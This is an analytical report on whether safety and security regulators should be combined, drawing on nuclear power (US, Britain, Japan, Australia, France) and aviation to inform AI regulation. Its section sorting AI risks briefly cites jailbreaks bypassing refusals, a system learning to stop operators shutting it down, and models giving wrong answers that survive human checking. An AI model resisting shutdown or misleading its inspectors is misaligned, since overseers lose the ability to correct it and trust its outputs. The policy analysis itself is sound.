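# Combining or separating safety and security regulators: lessons from other high-risk technologies for AI

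## What safety and security regulators do, and how AI risks divide between them

Nuclear power stations, airliners, chemical plants and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes can all injure large numbers of people, whether through accidents, such as a burst pipe or a pilot's mistake, or through deliberate acts, such as sabotage, theft or misuse of the technology. Governments regulate these industries against both. Some countries give the whole job to one agency and others split it between two, and an intelligence service often assesses who might attack. Artificial intelligence now raises the same question of whether one agency or two should do the job, because AI models can fail by accident and can also attract thieves and criminals. The older industries have tried both arrangements for decades, and their experience is the nearest thing to evidence on what would suit AI.

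### Two definitions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear standards, defines both terms in its 2022 glossary. Nuclear safety means achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. Nuclear security means the "prevention and detection of, and response to, criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" involving nuclear material, other radioactive material or the places that hold them. The agency adds that there is no exact distinction between the general terms "safety" and "security". A radiation release caused by sabotage falls under both, because security concerns intentional acts and safety, in the agency's broad sense, concerns harm from radiation whatever the cause.

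Narrower definitions of safety and security are more useful for dividing up regulatory work. In *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), an IAEA expert group distinguishes the two by the events each deals with. Safety is protection against unintended harm from causes such as earthquakes, floods, equipment failures, fires and operators misapplying procedures. Security is protection against people who mean to steal or do damage and who try to get round defences.

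*The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020) describes how scholars separate safety from security by the direction of harm as well as by intention. By direction, safety keeps the system from harming its surroundings, and security keeps the surroundings from harming the system. The two tests usually agree. An exception is earthquake-proofing a plant, which would count as security by direction because the threat comes from outside, although nobody calls it that. Another is a criminal using a properly working AI model to plan an attack, which is a security problem by intention but a safety problem by direction, and much of the confusion about AI starts with this kind of conflict.

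English has separate words for safety and security, but German (*Sicherheit*), Russian (*bezopasnost*) and Chinese (*anquan*) each use one word for both. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, recall that this mattered when American officials considered sharing nuclear expertise abroad. The officials could share safety techniques more freely than security techniques, which might expose weaknesses in their own defences, so they had to specify which they meant. Using one word can also cause technical problems. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, imagines reviewers in China examining a claim that a self-driving car has a countermeasure for every hazard its makers have identified. An attacker who got past the signature check on software updates could alter how the car perceives the road, and the claim would fail. If the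 paperwork calls everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not ask who might attack the car and how. Zhao proposes using *anbao*, which has the sense of guarding, for security, without renaming existing laws and standards.

### Why an attacker changes the arithmetic

For a regulator, the most important difference between an attacker and failing hardware is that the attacker looks for the weakest point and adapts. Inspecting one valve does not make the valve beside it corrode faster.

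Suppose a plant has ten weak points, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year, and each failure would do the same damage, *C*. One standard measure of risk, given in the IAEA's glossary, multiplies the probability of each event by its consequence and adds up the results. Here the risk is 10 × 0.01 × *C*, or 0.1*C* a year. Fixing any nine of the points would cut it by 90 per cent, to 0.01*C* a year, so engineers do not need to know which point would fail next.

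Now suppose that someone wants to cause the damage. How often the tenth point fails by itself no longer matters, because an attacker with time to examine all ten points will find that it is still open and cause damage *C*, the same as before the repairs. An attacker who can try only one point, and picks it blindly, used to succeed every time and now succeeds one time in ten, or three times in ten with three tries at different points. The value of the nine repairs therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn and how many attempts they can make. Even when an attacker could eventually succeed, failed attempts take time and may give them away. Nuclear operators rely on this, and the IAEA group describes a line of defence meant to delay intruders until the police arrive if it cannot stop them. Anyone reporting a 90 per cent reduction in security risk therefore needs to say which attacker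 they have in mind.

A safety engineer tries to minimize the sum of each possible harm's probability times its consequences, while a security engineer tries to minimize the largest loss an opponent could cause by choosing the route. Qi and colleagues call the second problem a minimax game and note that an attacker who controls the route can trigger, every time, a fault that would occur by accident only once in a million times. They concede that accident statistics also miss some rare disasters.

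Analysts have tried to apply the methods used for accidents to deliberate attacks, by estimating the probability of each kind of attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this is unjustified in general, because terrorists gather information and compare their options before they act. The estimate can even cause its own failure. If analysts judge a harbour the most likely target and guards move there, an attacker who learns of the judgement will go somewhere else, and the estimate will be, as Brown and Cox put it, less accurate than a random guess. Some numbers may still be useful in security, but a regulator cannot take them directly from the record of past incidents, as an accident analyst often can.

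*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) contrasts safety work, which can stop when society tolerates the remaining risk, at least until conditions change, with security against an adaptive opponent, which has no natural stopping point, so somebody has to choose one. In nuclear power, the state chooses it by defining a "design basis threat", the attacker that an operator must be able to defend against.

### Seven functions

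Safety and security regulators perform several distinct tasks. A 2024 IAEA technical report on nuclear power plants separately discusses rule-making, licensing, inspection and enforcement, the review of operating experience, and emergency planning. Counting inspection and enforcement as two and adding threat assessment gives seven functions. One body may perform them for both safety and security, or two or more bodies may divide them.

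| Function | What the work is | How it can be joined or split |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Judging who might attack and with what means | An intelligence agency may do it even where one regulator does nearly everything else |
| Rule-making | Setting the requirements that operators must meet | One set of rules can cover both subjects, or each side can write its own |
| Licensing | Deciding who may build and operate | One body can issue a licence after safety and security reviewers elsewhere have each examined the application |
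| Inspection | Checking on site that operators comply | Two agencies can send one joint team, and one agency can send two separate teams |
| Enforcement | Ordering changes, imposing penalties, withdrawing licences | Police and prosecutors handle crimes, whoever handles breaches of the rules |
| Incident investigation | Finding out what happened and why | After an attack the site may be a crime scene, where detectives work beside technical investigators |
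| Emergency response | Limiting the harm once something has happened | Radiation specialists may need to work alongside police and bomb disposal teams |

Seven functions that can each be joined or split independently allow 128 combinations, not counting partial splits, so two countries that both claim to have a single regulator may differ considerably in practice. Some functions are also hard to merge. In *A systems view of nuclear security and nuclear safety* (2023), two IAEA advisory groups call it unrealistic to aim for a regulator with its own force for physical law enforcement. They also note that some countries divide the work differently, giving nuclear material to one body and other radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, to another.

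### Four arrangements

Most real systems resemble one of four patterns. Suppose someone proposes new locked doors inside a plant, which would slow down firefighters as well as intruders.

The first pattern is a joint regulator that also assesses the threat. One body judges how dangerous the intruders are, weighs that against the danger of fire, and decides whether to lock the doors. In nuclear power, this is closer to a theoretical limit than a working model, because other parts of the state hold the relevant intelligence.

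The second is a joint regulator that still makes decisions on both safety and security, but relies on an outside agency to assess threats and perhaps on the police or the army to help stop intruders. As of 2023, the IAEA advisers listed Canada, Sweden, Britain and the United States among the countries with one nuclear regulator for both, and Australia and France among those with two.

In the third pattern, two regulators have a duty to consult. The security regulator must ask the safety regulator before it orders the doors. This duty does not determine which regulator prevails if they disagree, and a statute that creates it may leave that open.

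The fourth has two regulators and no such duty. The security regulator asks about fire only if someone there thinks to. If no one does, the operator receives two sets of orders and finds out for itself that they conflict.

The IAEA group reported in 2010 that many countries see advantages in a single regulator for nuclear safety and security, and it called a consultation mechanism essential wherever there are two. By 2023 the agency's advisers saw a growing number of single regulators and thought that coordination may be easier when staff work in one organisation. These are the judgements of experienced people, not comparisons of how many accidents or attacks each arrangement prevented. Bieder and Pettersen Gould found little research on how organisations manage safety and security together in practice.

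A merger does not remove the boundary between safety and security either. The IAEA noted in 2024 that a single regulator with separate internal groups for each also needs a coordination mechanism. If those groups never talk to each other, the country effectively has the fourth arrangement, even though both groups belong to one regulator.

### Sorting the risks of AI

AI risks come in at least four kinds that bear on who should regulate them. One is accidents, in which a model does harm that neither its makers nor its users wanted. Accidents are a safety problem by any definition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that, because of gaps in its training data, offers wrong medical advice to a user who relies on it.

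Theft of model weights is just as clearly a security problem. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. The thief can then use it without any of the checks that the developer runs on its own computers. As with stolen nuclear material, the damage may come later and far from the site that the regulator inspects.

Misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, is harder to classify as a safety or a security risk. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. Qi and colleagues describe a dispute over how much this matters. Critics point out that the bomb-making instructions a jailbroken model produces tend to be naive and impractical, so little harm follows. From a security point of view, a refusal that anyone can get around has failed, whether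 or not it has led to harm. The security view seems sounder for a regulator, because the refusals will still be weak when models are more capable. Lin and colleagues put misuse at the intersection of safety and security, and note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counted malicious use as a matter of safety.

Another risk is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Sorting the four risks by two questions shows how misalignment differs from the others.

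| Risk | Does a person intend the harm? | Can the source of the harm adapt to safeguards? | Usual category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | No | Safety |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Security by intention, though AI specialists often say safety |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Yes | Security |
| Misalignment | No | Possibly | Disputed |

In the older industries, hazards adapt to safeguards when someone intends harm and not otherwise, so regulators can treat unintended harm by estimating the probability of accidents. Harm from a misaligned AI model resembles an accident in that nobody intends it, but a model pursuing some aim may search for ways around whatever blocks it. Even a single remaining weak point would then be as exposed to the model as it would be to a burglar.

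Qi and colleagues describe two different sorts of problem. In one, a cleaning robot meets its goal of a room free of mess by switching off its own vision. That goal is badly specified, and ordinary testing should expose it. In the other, a system learns to prevent its operators from shutting it down. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a model may give confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though the model knows they are wrong. This makes inspection harder, because an inspector can assume that a pump behaves the same under test as in service, but cannot assume this of a system that can mislead the people who check it.

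Specialists disagree on how to classify misalignment. Qi and colleagues list alignment and loss of control as safety problems, and Lin and colleagues classify misaligned objectives the same way because no malicious person is involved. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines security as protection against malicious actors "other than the model itself", which excludes misalignment. By contrast, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI as the adversary in misalignment.

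The second question in the table is more useful to a regulator because the answer determines how to inspect. If a model can adapt to safeguards, an inspector has to look for the worst case, as a security inspector would, even though there is no human attacker. Divided oversight makes this harder. A safety regulator may lack people who think like attackers, and a security regulator may respond that it sees no attacker. If they have no duty to consult each other, each could reasonably assume that the other was handling the risk.

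### The argument that AI needs both disciplines

Qi and colleagues made an early case that AI risk management must cover both safety and security explicitly. They worry that researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and assume these include defence against attackers. Legislators who know the terms from aviation or nuclear power might then read the phrase narrowly and leave that defence out.

The paper's best evidence that safety work can neglect security comes from medical devices. American manufacturers already had to follow a framework for managing safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make them consider cybersecurity, and Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. The paper also reports that one developer's technical report on a language model used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five about the security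 of AI. This evidence is weaker because a word count shows what people call their work, and some of what the developer tested as safety may well have involved attacks. The paper also describes the opposite danger, that an organisation that cares only about determined attackers may discard a cheap filter because they can bypass it, even though it would have prevented many accidents.

Qi and colleagues ask that somebody look after each set of objectives. The first three of the four arrangements could all do that, so none of this is a case for a single regulator.

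Later writers tend to accept the distinction but disagree about what to do with it. Lin and colleagues build on the paper and want a firm boundary based on intent, so that funders and lawmakers can design separate measures for safety and security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) leans towards putting safety in charge. It argues that a threat is one type of hazard, so a safety framework can often include the analysis of attackers, while security methods alone are poor at measuring the harm an AI system may do. This approach works for listing harms and judging their severity, but it works less well for estimating their likelihood, where Brown and Cox's objection still stands. A safety body that absorbed the security work would therefore need to keep a separate method for that work.

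*The Conscience Fallacy* makes nearly the opposite complaint to the one made in 2024. It argues that the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers, and the laws that build on them, consist mostly of security, because they enforce boundaries the developer has drawn and offer little evidence that the risk of the whole system in use is acceptable. The British government had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a standard set of terms among the field's needs, because "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or addressing the effects of advanced AI on national security, and those are jobs for different agencies.

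## Nuclear power: joint regulators and divided ones

Countries with similar reactors have made different choices about whether one body should regulate both safety and security, so nuclear power is a good case for comparing the two arrangements. The arrangements differ less than they seem to, because even a country with a single nuclear regulator divides the work of stopping an attack among the state, the plant's operator, the regulator and the police or army.

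### How a plant prepares for an attack

The state first defines the design basis threat. According to the IAEA advisers' 2023 report, the definition covers the number of attackers, their weapons and explosives, what they know about the plant and whether an insider is helping them. A power company cannot define the threat itself because it does not see the intelligence. Threats also change, so the state has to tell operators how to adjust their defences when the danger rises.

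The operator then designs its defences. The IAEA expert group of 2010 wanted safety specialists to help identify the minimum set of equipment that the plant has to protect. These specialists know what happens when a pump or a cable fails, because they have studied the same failures as accidents. Reactors have spare systems for safety reasons, so attackers have to disable several systems to cause a release of radiation. The operator arranges fences, sensors, doors and guards around this equipment.

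The design works only if the guards arrive in time. Suppose attackers need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to the pumps and disable them, and the guards need five minutes to reach the pumps after an alarm. If the fence sensors work, the guards arrive with three minutes to spare. If those sensors are broken and the first alarm comes from the pump-house door, two minutes before the attackers disable the pumps, the guards arrive three minutes too late. The walls and doors are equally strong in both cases, but the delay they cause helps only after the attackers are detected.

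The regulator writes the requirements, reviews the operator's plan before granting a licence, and sends inspectors to check whether the plant follows it. In the United States, the regulator has also run mock attacks on power stations since 1991.

The state is mainly responsible for dealing with any threat stronger than the design basis threat. Police or soldiers reinforce the guards and retake the plant if attackers have seized it. Outside forces may not know which equipment keeps the reactor cool, so the IAEA group advised them to consult the operator before acting on the site. It also wanted operators and security forces to identify in advance the situations that would leave no time for consultation.

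Safety engineers have a matching concept, the design basis accident, which the plant must be designed to withstand. The two concepts differ mainly in who defines them.

| | Design basis accident | Design basis threat |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines it | The operator works it out and the regulator reviews it | The state |
| What it describes | An equipment failure, a human error or a natural event | An attacker's numbers, weapons, knowledge and inside help |
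| What the operator must show | That no unacceptable release follows, even on pessimistic assumptions | That its defences can stop this attacker |
| What lies beyond it | Some worse accidents, whose releases the design must still keep within limits, and then the emergency services | Police or military force |

An operator that thinks a design basis accident is unrealistic can challenge it by bringing calculations to the regulator, but it has much less to argue with when a threat assessment is based on intelligence it has never seen.

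The IAEA advisers point out that an attack within the design basis threat can cause an accident worse than the design basis accident. A security reviewer who approves the fences therefore needs to know what the safety reviewer has assumed about the pumps. Under divided oversight, someone has to arrange for the two reviewers to talk, whereas in a joint regulator they are already colleagues.

### What the international advisers recommend

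The two IAEA reports are INSAG-24 (2010) and AdSec/INSAG-1 (2023). INSAG-24 makes firmer recommendations for operators than for governments. It recommends that every operator put safety and security on the site under a single management structure, so that one chain of command balances them and directs the response to an emergency. On regulators, it only notes the advantages that many countries see in having a single one and recommends coordination where there are two.

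The IAEA advisers noted in 2023 that single regulators had become more common, but this is weak evidence that a joint regulator suits a country with fifty reactors. The count includes countries without nuclear power, most of which have one regulator for everything, probably because they have little to regulate beyond radioactive sources in hospitals and industry.

The advisers also described security practices that persist in joint bodies. Security rules tend to prescribe measures in detail, regulators write them without consulting the public, and security staff rely on other agencies for information about threats. Some countries have tried to make their approaches to safety and security more alike, and the advisers saw this mostly where one body regulates both.

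The IAEA has had trouble following the same advice. One department covers both nuclear safety and security, but it publishes safety standards and security guidance in separate series. Five specialist committees and a commission work on the safety standards, and one committee works on the security guidance. In 2009 a joint task force outlined a long-term plan to merge the two series under a "Commission on Safety and Security Standards". The agency has since added a security committee and a procedure for checking drafts against each other, but as of 2023 it had not merged the series. The IAEA advisers thought a common process would probably be more effective and cheaper. They conceded that merging even the top-level principles would not be simple, because the security series describes what a state must set up, such as criminal penalties, and this has no counterpart in safety.

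Officials who do the work were less sure that the number of regulators matters. In 2018 more than 120 people from 64 countries met in Vienna to compare their arrangements. According to an IAEA summary, some had seen safety and security staff work in isolation from each other within a single regulator as well as across two, which can lead a regulator to approve conflicting arrangements. They suggested that a joint regulator set up a small team trained in both subjects to look for matters of common interest, and that separate regulators commit to joint work in a document such as a memorandum of understanding. Several participants also warned that operators get confused when one regulator prescribes the measures and the other sets only the result, which can happen under either arrangement. The summary states that it is not a consensus, and some countries said they intended to keep their existing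 arrangements.

*Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), guidance from the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA), assigns duties to "competent authorities" without favouring either a single regulator for safety and security or two separate ones. Europe's security regulators have their own association, which endorsed the guidance as a step towards cooperation.

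None of this expert judgement rests on a controlled comparison of outcomes. Such a comparison would be very hard to make because serious attacks on nuclear plants are rare, governments keep many security failures secret, and countries tend to reorganise their regulators during other reforms. The remaining evidence comes from the histories of particular countries.

### The United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, licenses and inspects power reactors for both safety and security. It also plays an unusually large part in defining the threat. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commission issued four security orders to operators, including one in April 2003 that revised the design basis threat. Operators rewrote their security plans, and the commission had approved the new ones by 29 October 2004.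 The plants added guards, patrols and barriers, moved vehicle checks farther from the buildings and tightened background checks.

The commission learned from these changes that better security could get in the way of running a plant safely. NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned most of the orders into permanent rules and added others based on experience with the new plans, inspections and mock attacks. One of the new rules, 10 CFR 73.58, deals with the safety–security interface. It partly answered a petition for rules on plant changes that might weaken protection against sabotage.

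The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009) requires operators to "assess and manage the potential for adverse effects on safety and security", including effects on the emergency plan, before changing the plant or its security. These changes include maintenance, new procedures, changes to guards' assignments and restrictions on access. An operator that finds a possible conflict must tell the appropriate staff and act to maintain both safety and security.

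If a maintenance crew wants to run a hose through a security door for two days, the operator must first check whether the open door would weaken the plant's defences. If it would, the operator might post a guard there. The operator must also check the effect on safety before a security manager locks a door that reactor staff use. The rule gives neither safety nor security priority, and it requires the operator to find conflicts first, although the regulator knows both sets of requirements.

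The 2009 rules also covered both accidents and attacks. They required operators to plan how they would respond, with whatever resources were readily available, if they lost large areas of a plant to explosions or fire, even if the cause was an attack beyond the design basis threat. Much of this is ordinary safety engineering, and the equipment and plans are useful whether an earthquake or an aeroplane attack started the fire.

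In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the commission to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In a notice of 26 June 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed to loosen much of this system by deleting section 73.58. Section 73.55 would keep the main duty almost word for word, and operators' periodic security reviews would still have to cover the interface. But the rules would no longer list the changes that count or require operators to tell staff about conflicts and compensate for them. The commission said this level of detail is more appropriate for guidance, which operators do not have to follow.

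The deletion might not change how a conscientious operator behaves. It matters more to an inspector, who can now cite the word "maintenance" in the rule when an operator has failed to assess a maintenance job. Under the shorter text, the operator could answer that the job changed neither the plant's configuration nor its security. The proposal is also inconsistent, because it would put the duty to communicate conflicts and compensate for them in regulation for other sites that hold nuclear material of moderate strategic significance, but in guidance for reactors. The reason for this difference is unclear.

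Other parts of the proposal would change who defends the plant against attackers. Operators must currently have at least ten armed responders, but the NRC would let each operator determine its own minimum. With the commission's prior approval, an operator could rely entirely on police or other outside armed responders. Previously, the operator defended against the design basis threat and the state handled anything beyond it. Under this option, the police would also defend against the design basis threat, and the plant's barriers would have to hold until they arrived. If the police are 25 minutes away, the five-minute response in the earlier example becomes 25 minutes. The operator then has to make up the other 20 minutes through earlier detection or stronger barriers, and stronger barriers may also delay fire crews.

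The proposal would also reward safe designs. A "target set" is a combination of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause serious damage. If an operator could show that attackers could not disable any complete target set, even if guards and operating staff did not intervene, the NRC would relax some requirements for checking the reliability of the operator's employees. Evaluating that claim requires accident analysis, so the security decision would depend on safety expertise, which a joint regulator has alongside its security expertise.

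The commission estimated that the package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in the NRC announcement that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The public had until 27 July to comment. The package was apparently still a proposal in late October, when the commission completed a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that this was the first major change to reactor regulations that the commission had finalised under the executive order.

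The commission has already decided to inspect security less. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to retire eight of the 11 security inspection procedures and add two new ones (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). Baseline inspection would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41 to 48 per cent. By 2028 operators will run the mock attacks that the commission now leads. Commission staff will observe, and the commission will no longer label the results "effective" or "ineffective".

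Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the change will make the exercises more realistic, because operators know their own plants, and that both sides learn more when the exercises aren't scored. The NRC will still choose the target, and it says it keeps the power to review and approve the scenarios. The argument about learning has some merit, since safety regulators have long encouraged companies to discuss mistakes openly. But a mock attack also tests the plant's guards, and an operator that helps plan it has an interest in the guards doing well.

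None of these cuts results from having a joint regulator, and a separate security agency could have received the same order. The American case shows that combining safety and security regulation does little to determine how much security a country gets.

### Britain

Britain moved its nuclear security regulator into its safety regulator in stages. The Office for Civil Nuclear Security was part of the Department of Trade and Industry, while nuclear safety inspectors worked for the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace regulator. In 2007 the government transferred the security office to the executive's nuclear directorate. The directorate became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011 and remained an agency of the executive until 2014, when it became an independent public body under the Energy Act 2013.

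Integrating safety and security was only one reason for these changes. Britain was planning new reactors, and ministers wanted a nuclear regulator with enough freedom over pay and hiring to keep scarce specialists. The government kept some security work outside the regulator. It still decides what threat operators must plan for, and a separate armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, protects the most sensitive sites.

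The two disciplines took much longer to merge than the two offices. British safety inspectors traditionally set goals and let operators show how they would meet them, while the security rules were more prescriptive. ONR did not publish security principles on the goal-setting model until 2017, ten years after the transfer. The change removed the kind of mismatch that participants in the Vienna meeting complained about a year later. It also required operators to justify more of their security decisions to inspectors, so both needed people who could assess a security argument.

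One idea from those principles has since spread to other countries. WENRA drew on them when it advised that everyone responding to a nuclear event should be "cause agnostic" until they know what started it. A fire in a switch room may be an accident or the start of an attack, and responders should be ready for both. Two regulators could adopt this principle together, but a regulator that oversees responses to both accidents and attacks has a stronger reason to think of it.

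There is some evidence that security enforcement has remained strong inside the joint regulator. ONR prosecuted the company that runs Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, for failures in computer security between 2019 and 2023. The company pleaded guilty and was fined £332,500 in October 2024. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. However, the failures lasted about four years under a joint regulator, and it is unclear whether a separate one would have caught them sooner.

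### Japan

Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The main purpose of the reform was to end a conflict of interest, because the previous regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The new authority is responsible for safety, security and the accounting of nuclear material.

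The old agency had already dealt with both safety and physical protection at power stations, but this had not helped it see a connection between them. American officials had told it about the measures they introduced after 2001 to cope with large fires and explosions, but it did not pass them on to the power companies. The Japanese parliament's inquiry concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima Daiichi accident might have been preventable if the agency had told the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), about these measures and TEPCO had adopted them.

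The new authority has treated protection against attack as a condition of running a reactor. It gave operators deadlines for building emergency control facilities that could keep a reactor cool after a terrorist attack, such as the deliberate crash of an aircraft. Kyushu Electric Power missed the deadline for the first reactor at its Sendai plant and had to shut the reactor down in March 2020, although the authority had found no new fault in it.

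Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant with seven reactors on the Sea of Japan, is the best-known case. Two of the reactors passed the authority's main safety review in December 2017. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to get into the central control room. The authority then learned that intruder detectors had been broken in several places and that the substitute measures were inadequate. On 14 April 2021 it prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant. TEPCO could not start a reactor without loading fuel, so the security failures kept it from starting even the two reactors that had passed the safety review.

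The plant had been idle since 2012, so the order did not shut down any running reactors. The authority lifted the order on 27 December 2023, after two and a half years of extra inspections. TEPCO then had to wait for the local government's consent, and it restarted one reactor, unit 6, in January 2026. It shut the reactor down almost immediately because of an alarm in the control-rod equipment, then started it again in February.

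Supporters of joint regulators can point to the authority's leverage, since it had found the broken detectors and also controlled TEPCO's permission to operate. A separate security regulator could have had the same effect only if the law had let it stop a reactor, or if the safety regulator had agreed to act on its findings.

But in the same case, information was not shared promptly within a single organisation. The authority's staff heard about the borrowed identity card within about a day but did not tell the five commissioners who head the authority until January 2021. In the meantime, the commissioners had endorsed new operating rules for the plant as part of judging whether TEPCO was fit to run it. An employee entering the control room with someone else's card was plainly relevant to that judgement. Having a joint regulator did not prevent the isolated working that officials had described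 in Vienna two years earlier.

### Australia and France

The Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency regulates nuclear safety in Australia, while the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, part of the foreign ministry, regulates the security of nuclear material. This split owes more to history than to a theory of regulation. Australia first had to control nuclear material to meet its commitments under non-proliferation treaties, which the foreign ministry handles. Physical protection developed alongside that work.

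The two regulators' responsibilities overlap. The safety agency also asks applicants for a security plan, so the country's only operating reactor, a research reactor near Sydney, answers to both bodies on security. This duplication takes up the operator's time, but it also makes each regulator less likely to leave a problem to the other. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, ranked Australia first for protection against theft among countries with weapons-usable nuclear material. The ranking is based on laws, practices and national circumstances, and does not test whether guards could stop an attack. Still, it suggests that two regulators can produce a respectable system, at least in a country with one reactor and no nuclear power stations.

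France is a harder test because it has more than fifty power reactors. An independent authority regulates their safety, and a senior defence and security official in the energy ministry is responsible for their security. The division of responsibility also depends on the material, since the safety authority has become responsible for protecting radioactive sources against theft and misuse.

Until the end of 2024, the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN, from its French initials) gave technical advice to both France's safety regulator and its separate security regulator. Engineers who studied how a cooling system might fail worked in the same institute as people who studied how someone might sabotage it. Counting only the number of regulators would miss this shared expertise.

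On 1 January 2025 the French government merged most of IRSN with the safety authority to form the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR). The same reform moved IRSN's defence and security experts to the armed forces ministry, separating them from the safety experts with whom they had shared an institute.

The government wanted the merger mainly because it expected faster decisions if the experts and the decision-makers belonged to one organisation. Speed mattered because France planned to build at least six large reactors and extend the lives of old ones. Ministers also expected a larger body to attract specialists more easily. The security experts were a special case because much of their work was secret and served ministers directly, which would have fitted badly inside an authority meant to be independent of them.

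Opponents included the institute's unions and many members of parliament, and the National Assembly rejected the idea in 2023 before accepting a new version in 2024. Most of the opponents' objections concerned safety. They valued having a technical opinion from outside the authority that the public could compare with the authority's decision, and they feared that experts would soften their conclusions if they worked for the decision-makers. Parliament responded by requiring the new body to keep its expert assessments distinct from its decisions. Critics also warned that the reorganisation would be a distraction just as the workload was growing.

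The breakup of the institute received less attention than the merger, although it matters more for the relation between safety and security. Reviewers of a new reactor have to know whether an attacker could disable the main and backup cooling systems together, which requires experts on both cooling and attacks. In France these experts worked for the same institute until 2025, when the safety experts moved to an independent authority and the security experts to a ministry. They can still cooperate, but they now need agreements between the two institutions, staff with the right clearances, and managers on both sides willing to spare the time.

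The French reform is less than two years old, too recent to judge by accidents or intrusions. Faster licensing would also be weak evidence about security, because a regulator can speed up its decisions by removing duplication or by asking fewer questions. A more useful early sign would be whether safety and security analysts reviewing the new reactors still work on the same drawings before construction fixes the design.

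## Aviation: separation in the United States, partial merger in Britain

Aviation safety and security have had separate international rules for decades, but each government decides whether one agency handles both. The United States took security away from its aviation safety regulator after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Britain moved part of its aviation security work to its safety regulator in 2014.

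### Two annexes to one convention

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, agreed at Chicago in 1944, is the basic law of international flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that administers the convention, sets detailed standards in 19 annexes. Annex 17 covers security, which it defines as safeguarding civil aviation against "acts of unlawful interference", such as hijacking and sabotage. It dates from 1974, when hijackings were frequent. Annex 19, which dates from 2013, covers safety management and brings together requirements from several older annexes.

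The ICAO annexes on safety and security give governments different tasks. Annex 19 defines safety as keeping the risks of flying at an acceptable level, so someone has to decide what level is acceptable and check whether airlines achieve it. Annex 17 requires each state to keep the security threat under constant review and adjust its security programme when the threat changes. ICAO audits safety and security separately and publishes far more about the safety results.

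Neither annex calls for two regulators. Annex 17 requires each state to name an "appropriate authority" for security, which can be the safety regulator, a ministry or some other body. Its first objective for security work is the safety of passengers, crew, ground staff and the public, so a security measure that made flying more dangerous overall would be hard to defend under the annex itself.

### The joint American regulator before September 2001

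The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, used to regulate both aviation safety and security. Jane Garvey, who headed it in 2001, testified that airlines screened passengers and bags, airports secured their own grounds, and the FAA set the standards. The 9/11 Commission noted that Congress had also told the agency to promote the aviation industry, which sometimes conflicted with regulating it.

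The FAA's rules were supposed to create several layers of defence, so that one failure would not be fatal. The Commission found serious flaws in every layer that mattered for hijacking. In the first layer, intelligence, the FAA had a 40-person unit to assess threats, but other agencies gave it little information about terrorists inside the United States. An FBI warning from Phoenix in 2001 about extremists attending flight schools never reached FAA headquarters.

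The next layer was checking passengers' names and profiles. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while other government lists had many thousands. The longtime chief of the agency's aviation security division testified that he first heard of a State Department list of some 60,000 known and suspected terrorists at a Commission hearing in 2004. A computer program picked out some passengers for extra attention, but from 1997 staff only screened their checked bags for explosives or held the bags until the passengers had boarded, a precaution against bombers who plan to stay on the ground.

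The airlines' checkpoint guide allowed knives with blades under four inches. In 1993 the FAA had rejected a ban on all knives because small blades were hard to detect and more false alarms would have lengthened the queues. Crews had learned to give hijackers what they wanted and let the police or the military deal with them after landing. The United States had 33 armed air marshals, who flew on domestic routes only when travelling to or from international flights.

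If four layers each stop half of all attackers and fail independently, one attacker in 16 gets through. The FAA's layers did not fail independently, because the bag rule, the decision to permit some knives and the crew training were all based on the assumption that attackers wanted to survive. A hijacker willing to die could get past all of them. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure and routinely look for it in aircraft, for example where two hydraulic systems run through the same part of the tail. The FAA regulated both safety and security and had this expertise, but apparently nobody applied it to hijackers.

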